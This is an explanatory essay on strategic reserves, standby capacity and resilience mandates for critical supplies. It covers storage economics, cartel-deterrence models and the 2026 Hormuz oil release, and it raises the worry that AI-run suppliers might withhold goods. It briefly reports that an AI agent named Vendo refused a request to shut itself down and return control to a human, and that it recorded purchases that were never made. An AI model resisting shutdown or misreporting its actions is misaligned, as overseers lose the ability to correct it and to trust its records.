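# Strategic reserves, standby capacity and resilience mandates for critical supplies

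## Why critical supplies need buffers, and the worry about AI-run suppliers

A buffer is anything set aside in advance so that a service can continue after one of its inputs stops. It can be a stock of goods, such as oil in salt caverns or gloves in a hospital storeroom; production capacity that mostly sits idle, such as a vaccine plant kept ready for a pandemic; or a trained workforce. Governments keep buffers and require firms to keep them because most services depend on steady deliveries and fail soon after those deliveries stop.

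A café in Stockholm shows the problem on a small scale. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that studies AI safety by letting AI systems run real businesses, put an AI agent named Mona in charge of the café, with human baristas serving. (An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can take actions on its own, such as sending messages, placing orders and spending money.) Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that on some days Mona failed to order bread in time and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The baristas had the skill, the kitchen and the customers, so a few loaves in a freezer would have covered the gap.

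### Withholding, accident and shortage

Mona's missed order was an accident, whereas withholding means a supplier decides not to deliver an input it could deliver. Withholding also differs from a general shortage, in which there is too little of the good for everyone and even a willing supplier has to ration it or raise the price.

An accident, a shortage and a supplier's decision to withhold goods can leave a buyer equally short, but the prospects for recovery differ. A supplier that has had an accident loses money every day, so it works to resume deliveries. In a shortage, high prices draw in new production and push buyers to use less. When a supplier withholds goods, deliveries could restart at any time or never, and a better offer may not help. If the supplier knows the size of its customer's stock, it can also wait for the stock to run out. But withholding by a single supplier can be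 less severe than a shortage because its competitors' goods are still on the market, provided that the competitors exist and do not withhold too.

The definition of withholding does not depend on motive. It covers both a state that embargoes an enemy and a manufacturer that drops a hospital product because it can earn more by using its machines to make something else.

### What stocks, standby capacity and mandates buy

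A stock gives its holder time to find another source of supply. A hospital that uses 1,000 pairs of gloves a day and has 30,000 pairs in its storeroom can last 30 days without a delivery. If it has not found another source by then, it runs out, so the right size of a stock depends above all on how long it takes to replace the lost supply. A strategic reserve is a stock for emergencies that leaves storage only by a public decision or under a legal rule.

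Once started, an idle plant with a crew can replace lost output for as long as its own inputs last, which no stock can do. The crew is the expensive part. Capacity that is kept staffed, maintained and tested (warm standby) can start within days or weeks, while equipment stored without a working crew (cold standby) takes months or years. A stock can maintain the service during that delay, so stocks and standby capacity work better together than alone. Neither helps much if the standby plant buys its raw material from the supplier that has stopped delivering.

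A resilience mandate legally requires firms to hold stocks, diversify their suppliers or prove that they can keep operating through a disruption. The government spends little on goods because firms pay for them and pass on what they can to their customers, but it has to check that the goods are there. States can bind one another in the same way. Williams and Wright (1991), in *Public policies to supplement private storage*, described the rule of the International Energy Agency, then a group of 21 industrial countries, that each member must store at least a ninety-day supply of oil.

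### Why firms hold too little

Prices rise in a crisis, so the prospect of selling at a profit should encourage private firms to store critical supplies. It is therefore not obvious that governments need to intervene. In *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions*, Wright and Williams (1982) argued that a government has grounds to do so only if something distorts the private market. One such distortion, they argued, is that the government cannot rule out imposing a price ceiling in the future.

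Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a firm can buy a unit of some good for $100 and keep it for a year at a cost of $10 for space, spoilage and tied-up money. There is a one-in-ten chance of a crisis during the year. If none comes, the firm sells the unit for the $100 it paid. Its expected profit is then

*probability of crisis × (crisis price − purchase price) − storage cost.*

| What the firm expects in a crisis | Price it receives | Expected profit per unit | Does it store? |
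|---|---|---|---|
| A free market | $300 | $10 | Yes |
| The state releases its own reserve | $180 | −$2 | No |
| A price cap | $150 | −$5 | No |
| Seizure, with the purchase price as compensation | $100 | −$10 | No |

The fear of a cap can deter storage even if no law imposes one. With these numbers, a firm that puts the chance of a cap at more than two in three expects to lose money by storing. Managers have reason to suspect a cap, because the US government imposed price and allocation controls in the oil disruptions of 1973 and 1979. An analysis from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, accepts that this history gives the argument for a public reserve some sense. The concession carries weight because the analysis is otherwise hostile to the federal oil reserve. It calls the idea that officials would allocate the oil better than markets "laughable," and proposes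 that the government sell options on the oil so that buyers decide when it leaves storage.

The table's second row is awkward for governments because a public reserve that works lowers the crisis price, which reduces the reward for private storage. A government that buys a million barrels may therefore add less than a million to the country's total stock. In Wright and Williams's analysis, the right way to run a public reserve depends on how private firms respond to what the government does and to what they expect it to do. One attraction of a mandate is that it does not leave the size of private stocks to depend on such expectations.

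Even if firms expected no price cap and no public reserve, they would store too little, because they bear the whole cost of storage but only part of the loss from a shortage. Suppose the chance of a crisis in the example falls to one in 25. The expected gain from storing a unit is now $8, less than the $10 it costs, so a sensible firm stores nothing. But suppose each missing unit also does $700 of damage to people outside the sale, such as workers at a factory that has to close. Including that damage raises the expected benefit to $36. Williams and Wright listed such wider economic losses, along with price controls and national security, among the reasons people give for the US reserve. A hospital is in a similar position. It cannot sell its spare gloves at the crisis price without defeating the purpose of having them, and the benefit of keeping them goes to patients and does not appear in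 its accounts.

All of this depends on an estimate of how likely a crisis is. For oil, that estimate can be based on decades of disruptions, but there is no record of refusals by AI-run suppliers. A buyer with a tight budget will tend to treat a risk without a record as zero.

### The argument from gradual disempowerment

The fullest argument that such a supplier might refuse comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), and it doesn't assume that AI systems rebel. *Gradual Disempowerment* starts by explaining why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people openly steer these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that the institutions have needed people's work. The paper treats this second reason as more important and easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen these institutions do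 without that work.

In their example, a customer can count on finding coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn their living by supplying it, and because the customer has money, mostly from doing useful work too. By their figures, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy and labor receives about 60% of income. Governments have similarly depended on people for taxes, soldiers and clerks. Rulers have had less reason to listen to their citizens where this dependence is weak, as in "rentier states" that live on oil revenue.

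AI could loosen both ties. If it does most work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that hand decisions over, including decisions about investment and suppliers. Wages shrink as a share of income, and human customers as a share of demand. In the milder outcome, people remain well off but no longer decide much. In the worse one, the economy stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive, because other uses of the same land, energy and materials pay better. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to appear first as rising prices for resource-intensive goods, and only later as necessities that people in effect cannot get. They also quote a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because the deals close faster. This creates a closed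 "production web" with no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

The argument is weakest on money, because a supplier with no human staff still has reason to serve customers who pay, including hospitals. Hospital supplies would be at risk only if human buyers became poor relative to other bidders, or if the AI systems in charge pursued something besides revenue. Kulveit and colleagues grant that people might stay rich through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but they answer that redistribution moves the problem to the state, which would then support its citizens without needing them. This is hard to dismiss as a point about the long run, but it gives much less reason to expect a chemical firm to drop a water utility next year.

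The pace of change is still unsettled in theory. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people lose influence gradually, points out that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted. If decaying institutions slowed that progress, the process might stall partway. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that combine human and machine workers, shows how the change could instead be sudden. People's share of the work can fall smoothly where firms mix the two, but if an industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, a further improvement in AI can eliminate all the human firms at once when machine production becomes cheaper. This result is theoretical, and no industry has yet gone through such a change. A sudden change is still the more troubling possibility for a buyer, because the human-run competitors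 it meant to fall back on would all disappear together.

### How a human-run service comes to depend on AI-run suppliers

A human-run service is one in which people still make the decisions and do the essential work. An AI-run supplier is a firm in which AI systems make most of the production and commercial decisions, with little or no human control. A human-run service can easily depend on an AI-run supplier. For example, a water utility whose engineers, managers and repair crews are all human might buy chlorine from a chemical company that, over some years, lets AI systems schedule the plant, then set the prices, then choose which orders to accept. Nothing has changed at the utility, and nobody there made a decision about AI. The chlorine still arrives, but future deliveries now depend on a system that no person at either firm closely supervises.

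Public services are likely to replace staff with AI later than their suppliers do. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is strongest for firms that can lose their market, and a water utility seldom has a competitor. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a rough timetable that Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, gave at a conference. He thought AI could already replace people completely in a vending machine business, and might do so in about two years at a company like Walmart and in perhaps five in health care. Petersson sells this technology and his numbers are guesses, but the order is plausible. It implies a period in which hospitals still have human staff but the distributors that supply them do not.

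When AI replaces a supplier's staff, the supplier also loses people who can use their own judgment. A human dispatcher who knows that a pallet is going to a hospital can move it to the front of the line, or object when a manager cancels it. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about governments, where officials use their discretion and soldiers can refuse orders, but it applies to warehouses as well. An AI system might have the same scruples, but the hospital would then be relying on how a developer trained it.

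### AI-run firms at the end of 2026

Firms of this kind exist only on a very small scale. They grew out of *Project Vend*, in which the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven vending machines, with combined sales of a little over $14,000. By the spring of 2026, Andon Labs had moved on to the Stockholm café and to Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent named Luna.

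Neither has been a commercial success. The café took in $5,700 in about its first month and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Landymore. Luna started with $100,000 and was down to $60,000 by September, according to a report by the news site SFGate excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much the AI is in charge. Petersson told Fortune that people do the physical work in the businesses but make none of the decisions. The SFGate reporter thought that people still had to approve whatever Luna decided, and one clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store." Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder to look it up. Luna's two original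 hires are formally employed by Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

Others want to go further. Skyfall AI, a startup, plans to spend up to $1 million on a small online business and gradually let its AI take over pricing, marketing, finance and operations (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). In September Andon Labs opened a waitlist for Pion, an agent it designed to run any company. *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (International Business Times, 2026) describes one-person companies in which a founder works with a team of AI agents. These fall outside the definition as long as the founder makes the main decisions. None of these businesses supplies anything essential to a hospital or utility. But Andon Labs went from a vending machine to a café with staff in only about a year, and the losses of 2026 are poor evidence of what the next models will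 be able to do.

The coverage of these ventures contains no case of an AI-run firm cutting off a customer that depended on it. The closest example is a set of refusals by Vendo, an agent that Andon Labs lent to about 25 Fortune journalists before the conference. Lichtenberg said that it would not buy them firearms, marijuana or edible insects, and that it also refused when one of them asked it to shut itself down and return control to a human. Vendo also lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. A customer could not have told from those records whether Vendo had made a mistake or had decided to withhold the items.

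The absence of worse cases is weak evidence, because nobody yet depends on a firm like this for anything important. Customers did lose an important AI input all at once in June 2026, when two Anthropic models went out of service, but people made that decision. Fortune (2026) reported that the US administration had demanded that the company fix a flaw in the models' safeguards or take the models off the market.

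## How large a reserve should be

The stock a service needs depends on how large the gap in supply is and how long it takes to close. In a hypothetical example, a water utility uses 1,000 units of a treatment chemical a day and loses a supplier that delivers half of them. The utility can use 10% less by dosing more carefully, which leaves it 400 units short each day. A new supplier needs 30 days before its first delivery and another 60 to build up to 400 units a day.

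### The bridging rule

Let *D* be the daily need, *s* the share of supply lost and *m* the share of the need that users can save. The gap is then *D(s − m)* units a day. For the *T* days before replacement starts, the stock has to fill the whole gap, which takes *D(s − m)T* units. Replacement then grows at a steady pace and closes the gap after a further *r* days. Over that period it fills half of the gap on average, so the stock has to provide *D(s − m)r/2* more. Together:

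*stock needed = D(s − m)(T + r/2)*

For the utility this is 1,000 × 0.4 × 60, or 24,000 units. That is 24 days of cover, or 24 days of supply at the normal rate of use, yet it is enough for a 90-day disruption. Comparing days of cover directly with the length of a disruption is therefore misleading.

| Change to the example | Stock needed | Days of cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 | 24 |
| The utility cannot save anything | 30,000 | 30 |
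| It waits three weeks before ordering elsewhere | 32,400 | 32 |
| It loses all of its supply | 54,000 | 54 |
| Replacement starts after 180 days | 84,000 | 84 |

The delay in ordering is a particular danger when a supplier withholds goods. After a plant fire, the customer knows at once that it needs another source, but a supplier that is withholding goods can keep promising that the next truck is on its way. The utility needs another 400 units in stock for each day it believes these promises.

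The drawdown rate, the most that the holder can take out of storage per day, must also be at least *D(s − m)*, which is 400 units here. If the utility's pumps could move only 250 units a day, it would fall about 6,200 units short over the first 52 days, and that amount would still be in its tanks when the disruption ended.

### How much cover is worth paying for

The bridging rule gives the stock for one particular disruption and leaves open which disruptions to prepare for. Economists answer that by looking at the last unit stored. It is worth adding another unit as long as

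*yearly chance of needing it × its net value in a shortage > its yearly holding cost,*

where the net value is what the unit is worth to users in a shortage, less its normal price. The chance falls as the stock grows, because only long disruptions reach the last units. Suppose that holding a unit costs $2 a year and that its net value in a shortage is $100, so that storing it pays if the chance of needing it is above 2%. If the yearly chance of a disruption is 3% for one that lasts at least 60 days and 1.5% for one that lasts at least 90, the utility should stop somewhere between the two. But if a missing unit makes people ill and does $1,000 of harm, the threshold drops to 0.2%, and even a disruption that happens once in 200 years justifies some stock.

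Few private investors would wait 200 years for a return. The Roosevelt Institute's *Buffer Stocks and Better Futures* (2025), an essay from a progressive think tank, argues on similar grounds that the public sector is best placed to pay for storage against the worst shocks.

The chance of a disruption is the hardest of these numbers to find. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a way to derive it from the prices of traded options, which reflect what traders expect of future prices. That may work for oil, but it would not help a utility whose chemical has no options market. An option price also cannot separate the risk of a refusal from the risk of a hurricane. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University would rather treat the US oil reserve as insurance than look for its optimal size through cost-benefit analysis. The comparison is a good reason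 to give weight to rare, severe losses, but the government would still have to decide how large the reserve should be.

### Stock or standby capacity

For a long enough disruption, it is cheaper to keep a plant ready than to keep filling warehouses. Let *h* be the yearly cost of holding one unit and *f* the yearly cost of keeping ready the capacity to make one unit a day. Covering a gap of one unit a day for *L* days from stock alone takes *L* units and costs *hL* a year. Standby capacity costs *f*, plus *hA* for a stock to cover the activation time *A*, the days between the decision to start the plant and its first usable output. Standby is therefore cheaper if

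*L > f/h + A.*

With *h* at $2, *f* at $100 and an activation time of 30 days, the stock and the standby plant cost the same if they must cover 80 days. For the utility's gap of 400 units a day, that cost is $64,000 a year. To cover 180 days, the stock would cost $144,000, while the standby plant would still cost $64,000. In the utility's own case, the stock is cheaper, at $48,000, because replacement builds up gradually and the 24,000 units it needs equal only 60 days of the full gap.

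Standby capacity is more attractive for goods that spoil. If expiry raises the holding cost to $10 a unit, the break-even point falls to 40 days. If the plant takes 120 days to start instead of the planned 30, the break-even point rises to 170 days. More seriously, the bridging stock runs out 90 days before the plant produces anything.

### Filling and releasing the stock

A reserve's manager also has to decide when to buy and how fast to release. *A Dynamic Programming Model of the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (Teisberg, 1981) uses dynamic programming to find the best policy for the US oil reserve, working backward from the end of the planning period. For every combination of stock level and market condition, the model compares the value of using a barrel now with the expected value of keeping it for later.

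A manager should therefore not always release as much as possible in the first days of a crisis. Suppose a barrel is worth $150 today. There is an 80% chance that the disruption continues and the barrel is worth $200 tomorrow, and a 20% chance that the disruption ends and it is worth $100. The expected value tomorrow is $180, so the barrel should stay in storage. Teisberg's model also includes tariffs and import quotas alongside the reserve. In the model, the reserve's effectiveness depends heavily on how far oil supply responds.

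Oren and Wan's *Optimal Strategic Petroleum Reserve Policies* (1986) simplifies the problem by assuming one fixed rate for filling the reserve and another for drawing it down. Supply in the model switches at random between normal and short. Oren and Wan gave up some precision to test many assumptions, which they considered important given the quality of the oil data, and the data for most other goods are worse.

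It is better to fill a reserve in calm times. *Stockpiling and Shortages* (Klumpp and Su, 2024), a study of the toilet paper shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes how people stockpile when they expect a shortage, which deepens the shortage and encourages more stockpiling. This can happen when supply falls short of demand and prices cannot rise to balance them. A government that starts to build its reserve after deliveries have become unreliable would add to the shortage in the same way.

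### When public stocks displace private ones

If each unit the government buys leads private firms to hold *k* fewer units, the government must buy *Q*/(1 − *k*) units to raise the country's total by *Q*. With *k* at one quarter, it must buy 32,000 units to add 24,000. Firms cannot cut their stocks below what they need for daily operations, so once they reach that level, each additional public unit adds a full unit to the total.

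A government has to weigh this cost against the benefits of the public stock. Wright and Williams found that public storage can greatly reduce the harm from an expected price ceiling. A government could also try to convince firms that no ceiling will come, but the economists Horwich and Weimer argued in 1984 that an essentially free-market response to an oil disruption was likely only if the government had prepared substantially for it. Without a working reserve and emergency help for the people high prices hurt most, politicians would find it hard to resist controls.

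Private firms could also undo a public release by buying the oil and storing it. Hubbard and Weiner (1986), in *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry*, took this risk seriously because many people had blamed private hoarding for much of the price rise in two of the previous three oil shocks. They found that private stockpiles did not absorb public releases. This is reassuring about what happens during a crisis, but it does not show how much less firms store in the years before one.

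*Strategic oil stocks and public-private interactions*, a report that models public and private storage together, put the best size for the US public reserve at well below one billion barrels unless disruptions were severe or likely to persist.

### Suppliers that respond to the reserve

All of these calculations assume that the chance of moving from normal to disrupted supply does not depend on the size of the stock. This assumption is explicit in *markov.gms*, a small version of Teisberg's model that comes with the GAMS optimization software. It is reasonable for hurricanes, but a supplier that can see the stock may price or withhold its goods differently because of it.

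Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, studied a cartel that cares only about profit and sells to a country whose government can store the good. In their simplest model there are two periods. At a price *p*, consumers want *K − ap* units in each period. In the second period the government releases a stock of *S*, so the cartel sells only *K − ap − S*, and the price that maximizes its revenue is

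*p = (K − S)/2a.*

Without a stock, the cartel would charge *K/2a*. Every stored unit therefore lowers the later price. The cartel foresees this and charges more in the first period, while the government is buying. With a discount rate of 5%, it charges 3.4% more than the ordinary monopoly price in the first period and 27.6% less in the second. Consumers end up 7.7% better off after paying for the stock.

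The cartel gains too, by 6.0%. It could keep charging the monopoly price, and the government's purchases would then only bring its revenue forward. It would choose another price only if that left it even better off. The government buys high and sells low, which no private trader would do, so private storage cannot replace a public reserve held for this purpose.

Over longer periods the buyer gains more. With no end date, consumers gain 71.8% and the cartel 5.6%. The government never has to use the stock, because the threat of releasing it keeps the price down. But with rough figures for oil in 1975, including production and storage costs, the stock comes to nearly six years of consumption.

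Releasing reserves lowers the world price for all importers, including those that store nothing, so countries have reason to leave the expense of stockpiling to each other. In the two-period model, two equal countries acting separately hold less than 60% of what a single country would. Members of a stockpiling alliance gain proportionately less than importers that stay out of it.

Stockpiling can even hurt the buyer if the total supply of the resource is limited, as it is for oil and minerals. In one of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, a cartel raises its first price by 14% because it knows the government will still want to stockpile. Consumers end up about 7% worse off than if storage had been impossible. The government would do better if it could commit in advance to a much larger stock, but once the cartel has set its price, the government no longer has a reason to buy that much.

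### When a reserve deters withholding

A cartel that only sets prices still sells in the second period, but Nichols and Zeckhauser also considered one that can commit to selling nothing then unless the government first buys a large stock at a high price. If the government buys the stock, the cartel later supplies the good for free. With a 5% discount rate, their formulas give a first-period price 31% above the monopoly level and leave consumers with less than half the benefit they would have had if nobody could store anything. The government could refuse and store enough to get by, but it would have to buy that stock at the same high price.

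The threat works only if the government believes the cartel would give up all of its later revenue to carry it out. If the buyer, rather than the cartel, can make a binding commitment, the buyer captures the gains from storage and the cartel earns no more than it would have without a reserve. *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources* (Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi, 1984) starts from the related premise that countries cannot enforce long-term oil contracts across borders, so the price they negotiate depends partly on how well the importer could withstand an embargo. A reserve can therefore pay for itself by lowering prices even in years when no oil is drawn from it.

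*Choosing the overall size of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, a report from Carnegie-Mellon University, used game theory to size the reserve because ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses the reserve's power to deter an embargo. Ahn (2007), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence*, extended this approach to a contest with no end date between the United States and OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. As long as OPEC produces at the competitive level, the United States only adds to its reserve as its consumption grows. If OPEC cuts output, the United States releases oil to push the price back down, and then both return to normal. OPEC knows that the reserve holds enough oil for only a certain number of these releases. After the last one, OPEC could restrict output forever, so the reserve deters it only if its losses before then would outweigh its profits afterward.

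In the base case this takes 505 days of US consumption, when the actual reserve held about 30.

| Change to Ahn's base case | Reserve needed, in days of consumption |
|---|---|
| None | 505 |
| Cutting output costs OPEC seven times as much | 338 |
| Oil provides 10% of OPEC's income instead of 43% | 365 |
| Only half of OPEC, by output, takes part | 394 |
| Industrial countries pool their reserves | 409 |
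| Other producers and consumers respond less to prices | 688 |

Ahn recommended at least 400 days, or 7.9 billion barrels, many times the size implied by the model of public and private storage. The estimates differ mainly because Ahn's reserve has a far more ambitious purpose. He used "embargo" to mean any cut in output below the competitive level, so his reserve would have to stop OPEC from acting as a cartel at all. Deterring a refusal to sell to one country should take a smaller reserve, since that country could buy from other sellers.

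### Outlasting a reserve

How long a supplier will withhold deliveries depends largely on what it loses by waiting. Suppose the utility's supplier earns $2,000 a day from its sales there and stops deliveries to win a price increase worth $100,000 to it. The utility's 24,000 units would last 60 days. If the supplier has to wait until they run out, it loses $120,000, which is more than the increase is worth. If the increase is worth $1 million, waiting is profitable, and the utility would need 500 days' stock, or 200,000 units, to eliminate that profit.

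If a new supplier can close the gap by day 90, however, the original 24,000 units last until then and the utility never has to give in. The first supplier gains nothing from waiting, however much the price increase would have been worth. A modest stock with a reliable replacement can therefore deter a supplier when a stock eight times as large, held alone, would barely do so. The supplier has to know about both, though, because if it knows only the size of the stock, it can work out how long to wait.

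Some suppliers also lose less by waiting than others. One that can sell the same goods to another buyer at the same price loses almost nothing. Konrad and Thum point out in *Elusive Effects of Fossil Energy Resource Export Embargoes* that a country that does not sell its oil still has it in the ground. They were writing about sanctions on exporters, but the same reasoning suggests that an oil exporter can withhold supplies for longer than a firm whose goods spoil or whose plant stands idle. Ahn noted that exporters had also built up large cash reserves to withstand a price war, so even 400 days might be too few.

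A supplier that cuts off a utility may not want a concession. If a chemical firm, whether run by people or AI systems, drops the utility because another customer pays more, no reserve will deter it, and the utility has to find a replacement supplier.

A full reserve can weaken the incentive to look for a substitute. *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) studied reserves under the threat of embargo, and *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources* (Bahel, 2011) added the option of paying for research into a substitute. In Bahel's model, the incentive to develop the substitute grows as the reserve runs down. That makes sense if embargoes come at random. But if a supplier is watching the stock, it is risky to leave most of the research until the reserve is low, because that is when withholding supplies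 works fastest.

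## Oil reserves and the Hormuz crisis of 2026

Governments have stored oil against embargoes for half a century. In 2026, after war had nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, they agreed to release more of it than ever before. They released a great deal of crude, though more slowly than promised. By the summer, however, the worst shortage was of diesel and jet fuel, which refineries must make from crude.

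### The 90-day rule

Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, the year after Arab producers imposed an oil embargo. Each of its 32 members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net oil imports and be ready to release them jointly, as the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* explains. Net imports are imports minus exports, averaged over the previous calendar year. The IEA deducts 10% from each country's stocks for oil that can't be removed from storage, such as the layer at the bottom of a tank. A country with net imports of a million barrels of crude a day that stores only crude therefore needs 100 million barrels.

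The 90-day requirement is based on net imports, so it can amount to less than 90 days of a country's total oil use. A country that produces half of its oil and imports the rest must hold only about 45 days' worth of its total use. That stock would still last 90 days if all imports stopped and domestic production continued. By the bridging rule, this is the right stock for a country that loses all of its imports, does not reduce its oil use and finds a full replacement on day 90. A net exporter has no obligation, even though a shortage elsewhere raises its prices too.

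Governments can own oil reserves themselves, as in the United States, set up an agency to hold them, as in Germany, or require importers, refiners and wholesalers to hold them, as in Switzerland. Some countries combine these methods. Oil that firms keep for their ordinary business also counts toward the reserves. A company short of oil can buy a "ticket" from another firm, which then reserves some of its stock, typically for three months, and must sell it to the ticket holder in a crisis. Some countries keep part of their stock abroad under agreements between governments. Tickets and stocks held abroad save the cost of building tanks, but they depend on another firm or government handing over the oil when it is most valuable.

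In March 2026 the members had more than 1.2 billion barrels in public reserves and firms held roughly another 600 million under government obligation, according to Gaudiaut (2026), in *How long would countries' oil stocks last?*

When a disruption begins, the IEA's staff estimate the lost supply and consult the members, which normally takes a couple of days. Each country's share of a release depends on its share of the members' oil consumption. Members can also restrict driving, switch to other fuels or relax fuel standards. Before 2026 they had released stocks together five times: in 1991 before the Gulf War, in 2005 after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, in 2011 during the Libyan civil war, and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

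The 90-day rule does not specify whether the stock should be crude or refined fuel. Countries with many refineries tend to store crude, which costs less to hold and leaves them free to decide later which fuels to make. European Union members must keep at least a third of their stocks as refined products.

### Salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana

The largest single reserve in the system during the crisis was the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which Congress authorized in 1975. Its oil is stored in 60 caverns in underground salt domes at four sites near the Gulf of Mexico. An average cavern is about 200 feet across and 2,550 feet high, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2025).

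To get oil out, operators pump water from a river or lake into the bottom of a cavern. The oil floats on the water and rises through a well into a pipeline. To put oil in, they pump it down the well, which forces out the salty water below. Fresh water dissolves some of the cavern's salt walls, so each drawdown enlarges the cavern and brings it closer to its neighbors. Engineers designed the caverns to stay stable through five full drawdowns.

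The reserve can nominally deliver 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days, starting within 13 days of a president's order. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* attributes the daily rate to the capacity of the pipelines and ship terminals around the caverns. Operators have never come close to that rate. In 2022 they released about a million barrels a day for six months, a little over 20% of the nominal rate. Even that required repeated emergency repairs, according to *Energy Security* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

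GAO was more concerned about the reserve's wells than its caverns. Oil and gas wells have an average design life of 20 to 30 years, and the second-newest well in the reserve is 38 years old. Most caverns at the West Hackberry site have only one well, so a failure would trap the oil until crews drilled another. Oil also warms underground and gives off toxic, flammable gases when it reaches the surface. A technical committee found in 2023 that seven of the reserve's eight delivery streams could not reach their required maximum rates, because of these gases or because too little oil was left. Citing GAO's findings, S&P Global's *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1983* (2026) reported that by December 2025 the reserve could deliver only roughly 2.7 million barrels a day, about 61% of its design rate, and refill at 56% of its design rate.

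Oil can leave the reserve through a sale or an exchange. The president must find that there is a severe interruption in energy supply before an emergency sale. In an exchange, companies borrow oil and later return it with extra barrels as a premium. An exchange needs no such finding because the law treats it as a way of acquiring oil, as the policy group Employ America explains in *A Quick Reaction to the SPR Exchange*. Congress has also ordered sales just to raise money. These have removed nearly 170 million barrels, almost as much as the US pledged in 2026.

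### The pledge of March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran responded by threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait. On March 11 the IEA's members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest release in the agency's history, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). The United States pledged 172 million of these barrels. Its first shipments left on March 20, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Begins Delivering SPR Barrels at Record Speeds* (2026).

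Four hundred million barrels of oil equals only 20 days of the normal flow through Hormuz, which is 20 million barrels a day. The plan was to deliver it over 120 days, which EPRINC's *U.S. Crude Inventories, Strategic and Commercial, in the Wake of Hormuz* (2026) converts to 3.3 million barrels a day, about a sixth of the normal flow. The shortfall was smaller than the full 20 million barrels a day because Saudi Arabia could send some crude by pipeline to the Red Sea and some tankers still got through the strait.

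| Flow of oil in 2026 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Through Hormuz before the war | 20 |
| US reserve, nominal maximum | 4.4 |
| All IEA members, as planned | 3.3 |
| All IEA members, average until July | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| US reserve, peak in mid-May | 1.4 |
| US reserve, average from March 11 to July 10 | 0.8 |

By July about 290 million barrels, or 73% of the pledge, had reached the market, according to *Beyond Crude*, a commentary from the Center on Global Energy Policy (Mitrova, Palacios and Sternoff, 2026). The US reserve was further behind. It fell from 415 million barrels before the war to 316.5 million on July 10, just after the 120 days ended, so it had delivered less than 60% of the American share. Delivering the full share on time would have required an average of about 1.4 million barrels a day, roughly the rate of the reserve's fastest week, when it released nearly 10 million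 barrels.

In ChinaTalk's podcast transcript *China and the Iran War Oil Shock That Wasn't*, Arnab Datta of Employ America said the peak had beaten many analysts' expectations and credited a ten-year repair program. GAO judged the same program much more harshly because it had run late and dropped one of the four sites. Both could be right, since the repairs raised the peak, but the sites that the program left out or unfinished still limit what the reserve can do.

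### Lending the oil

The release was slow partly because the wells and pumps were old, and partly because at times companies did not want the oil. The government lent all of its 172 million barrels through exchanges and asked for a large premium. In the first round, companies borrowed 45.2 million barrels and agreed to return 55 million, a premium of 22%. In May the premium reached about 28%, or 15.1 million extra barrels on a loan of some 53 million, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *DOE Awards Contracts for 53 Million Barrel SPR Oil Exchange*.

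A company that borrows a barrel, sells it and later buys oil to repay the loan makes a profit, before interest and handling, only if

*price now > (1 + premium) × price at the time of return.*

Suppose the premium is 24% and the company expects oil to cost $80 when it has to return the barrels. Borrowing is profitable only if oil sells for more than $99 today. If hopes of peace lower today's price to $85, borrowing is profitable only if the premium is below about 6%.

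On June 10, the US Department of Energy offered to lend 40 million barrels of oil, but only the trading company Vitol took any, borrowing 500,000. ClearView Partners, a research firm, told its clients that bidders may have expected near-term prices to fall as the strait reopened. The United States and Iran reached a preliminary agreement on June 18, but it collapsed in July. By then the US government had lost several weeks in which it could have moved oil to refineries.

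A release that slows when prices fall has some merit, since the premium makes borrowers weigh today's price against a later one, as the manager does in Teisberg's model. But companies act on the prices they expect, and if traders are too optimistic about peace, too little oil is released. The government also cannot force companies to borrow the full amount it has promised its allies. It could have asked for a smaller premium or sold the oil outright, giving up some future barrels for faster delivery.

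### Crude without refineries

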